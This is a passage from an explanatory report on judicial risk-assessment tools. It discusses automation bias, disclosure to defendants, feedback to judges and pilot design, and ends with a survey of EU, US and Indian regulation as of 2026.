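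A court could print both the score and the recommendation, with the local percentages beside the score and a note that the recommendation is court policy. A judge could then reject the policy without doubting the forecast. No study has tested this format on judges.

The evidence on whether to show judges the score before or after they make their own estimate is weaker, and a study that directly compared the two orders in lay people found no effect. A court could still have judges write down their own estimate first, to measure how much the score influences them. If hearings last only five minutes, the court could ask for this in a random tenth of cases.

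Requiring judges to give written reasons for overriding a risk tool would probably make them follow it more often. New Jersey's bail reform law, in force since 2017, requires judges who depart from recommended release conditions to explain why in the release order. There is indirect evidence from Virginia, where judges must justify departing from the sentencing guidelines but can ignore the risk tool's recommendation without explanation. They follow the guidelines much more often. The guidelines and the tool's recommendation differ in other ways too, so the need to give reasons may explain only part of the gap.

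If judges must give reasons only when they override the tool, agreeing becomes the easier option whether or not the tool is right. A better rule would require a judge who overrides the tool to name a fact that the score leaves out, and a judge who agrees with it to confirm that the recorded facts are correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research, mostly in aviation, suggesting that people who must answer for their decisions show less automation bias, but nobody has tested such a rule in court.

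### What should defendants and judges find out?

Experiments give a court little guidance on how disclosure affects defendants' trust, since the participants only imagined being in court. The better argument for disclosure is that it lets defendants correct mistakes. In Allegheny County, the fault was discovered only some time after the tool went into use. The county then made it public, which De-Arteaga and colleagues say few organisations do.

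A defendant could check the PSA's nine facts in a few minutes. The court should give the defendant the list, with the points for each fact, before the bail hearing, because a later correction may come too late to keep them out of jail.

Judges also need to know how their overrides turn out. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, feedback made lay people much better at forecasting violent rearrest. In a much smaller experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, which also did not test judges, feedback had no noticeable effect on how people used a program's advice.

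A court that tells judges only about failures could make them too harsh, as alarming cases did in the mid-Atlantic city. Suppose a judge releases 50 people whom the tool recommended jailing, and 35 of them return to court without a new arrest. Unless the court reports both outcomes, the judge will probably hear about some of the 15 failures but none of the 35 successes.

Overrides in the other direction are harder to assess, because nobody sees how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The court could show the judge what happened when colleagues released people with similar records. That comparison is imperfect, since the jailed defendants may have differed in ways the records don't show, but it is better than no information.

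### How to pilot a risk tool

A pilot can begin with staff calculating scores without showing them to judges. The court then learns how well the tool ranks local defendants whom judges release and how often its advice differs from what judges decide without it. Adler and colleagues recommend this kind of trial run for any AI in the justice system, even AI that doesn't affect anyone's liberty.

The next step is to show the scores in some cases, and the obvious method is to choose those cases at random, as Dane County did. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this may give the wrong answer, because a judge's reaction to one score can depend on the scores that came before. They model three possibilities:

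- judges follow the tool more if they see it more often, because they like to decide consistently;
- judges follow it less if it rates many people as high risk, because they can't act on every warning;
- judges follow it less if they see it make mistakes.

In the simplest version of the first model, this is the chance that a judge follows the tool when they would otherwise have disagreed:

chance of following = b + a × share of earlier cases in which the judge saw a score

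Here b is the judge's basic willingness to follow the tool, and a is how much that willingness grows with exposure. Suppose b is 0.2 and a is 0.4. Suppose also that in 30 of every 100 cases, the tool recommends cash bail when the judge would have released the defendant without cash bail. The judge and the tool agree in the other 70.

| How often the judge sees a score | Chance of following | Decisions changed per 100 cases with a score |
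|---|---|---|
| In half of cases | 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 12 |
| In every case | 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6 | 18 |

Under the first model, a pilot that showed scores in a random half of cases would find 12 changed decisions per 100, but a court that then used the tool in every case would see 18 per 100. Under the second model, the pilot would overestimate the number of changed decisions, because judges would see fewer warnings than after full adoption and so take each one more seriously.

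Raji and Liu recommend randomising judges as well as cases. A court could assign some judges to see a score in every case, some in half and some in none. If judges who see a score in every case respond to scores differently from those who see one in half, that would suggest that how often judges see scores affects how they use them.

They also simulated different designs with the Dane County data. Changing how often each simulated judge saw a score changed the tool's estimated effect by as much as tenfold for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulation assumes that judges behave as the models predict, so it shows how large the problem could be but doesn't establish that the problem exists.

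The Dane County researchers tested whether scores in some cases affected decisions in others and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test shuffled the order of the cases but left the overall share of cases with scores unchanged, so it couldn't detect an effect of that share.

Randomising judges requires many more cases, because one judge's decisions resemble each other. A standard formula gives the number of independent cases that a pilot is worth:

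effective cases = total cases ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of cases per judge and r is how similar one judge's decisions are to each other, from 0 (no more alike than different judges' decisions) to 1 (identical). With 20 judges, 200 cases each and an r of 0.05, a pilot of 4,000 cases gives about as much information as 365 independent cases. A county with two judges couldn't separate the tool's effect from the difference between the judges, so small courts would need to run a pilot together.

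The pilot should also use the cut-offs and release matrix that the court plans to adopt. A lower cut-off labels more people as high risk, which could change how judges react to the label. Before the pilot starts, the court should decide which results would lead it to drop the tool.

A pilot's success may not last, because judges may lose confidence in the tool as they see more errors, and the tool may become less accurate as the population changes. Laux and colleagues argue that an AI system's trustworthiness needs continuing checks and can't come from a label given before the system goes on sale.

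### What the law allows in December 2026

The European Union's *AI Act* bans some predictions of offending and regulates others. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban doesn't apply when a system supports a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. A tool that forecasts crime solely from someone's profile is therefore illegal, while one that helps a judge assess a convicted person is probably allowed as a "high-risk" system, which must meet strict requirements.

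The EU AI Act lists as high-risk those tools that assess the risk of offending or reoffending for law enforcement, which includes carrying out criminal penalties as well as police work. A separate entry covers AI that helps courts interpret facts and apply the law. The European Commission's example is a system that drafts small claims decisions. A risk tool could fall under either entry, depending on who uses it and for what.

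Some listed systems can avoid the high-risk requirements through an exception. The European Commission says in its guidance that the exception doesn't cover tools that predict who will become a victim of human trafficking, because these tools profile individuals. The same reasoning should apply to tools that score a person's risk of reoffending.

These requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027. Until then, a European court has to decide for itself how much evidence to demand from a tool's supplier.

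In the United States, the rules vary by state. Virginia requires a human to make the decision, and Wisconsin requires warnings about COMPAS. Both rely on the kind of human oversight that Green criticises. A 2019 Idaho law instead opens the records used to build and validate pretrial tools to public inspection. It also lets defendants see the calculations behind their own scores, and stops developers from using trade secrecy to prevent this. Under that law, a developer could not have kept the formula secret from Loomis at a bail hearing. None of these rules requires evidence that judges decide better with the tool.

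India may go further than either. The Supreme Court of India's draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* would forbid courts to use AI for risk scoring for any purpose, including bail, flight risk and reoffending, and no authority could relax the ban. The draft otherwise sets a presumption in favour of responsible AI adoption, and would even allow AI to advise on sentencing if a human makes the decision. Officers couldn't escape accountability for a clearly wrong decision by blaming an AI's output.

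The Supreme Court of India published the draft regulations on 3 June 2026, and its *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026) gave the public until 15 July to respond. The regulations take effect in the Supreme Court, or in a High Court's area, only when that court's chief justice issues a notification. In late November, the Hindi news outlet Jagran still described them as a draft.

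The same month, former Chief Justice D. Y. Chandrachud spoke against basing bail on probability scores. Jha reports in *Bail can't be based on probability scores* that Chandrachud proposed five tests for AI in court. One requires human control of decisions. Another rules out AI probability scores in matters of liberty, so a score would fail that test even if it only advised a judge. The other three require a court to tell litigants when it uses AI in their case, reach people without digital access, and keep court data secure.

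Chandrachud's position protects defendants from scores that judges can't explain or lawyers can't challenge. Its weakness is that judges would still have to guess who might flee, with no way to audit those guesses.

The Indian ban may also not cover the simplest tools. The draft defines AI as a machine-based system that infers and learns from data, and risk scoring as the use of such a system to score a person. If the regulations take effect as written, a court could not use a machine-learning model to estimate flight risk, but it could perhaps still have a clerk calculate a risk score by adding up nine entries on paper.
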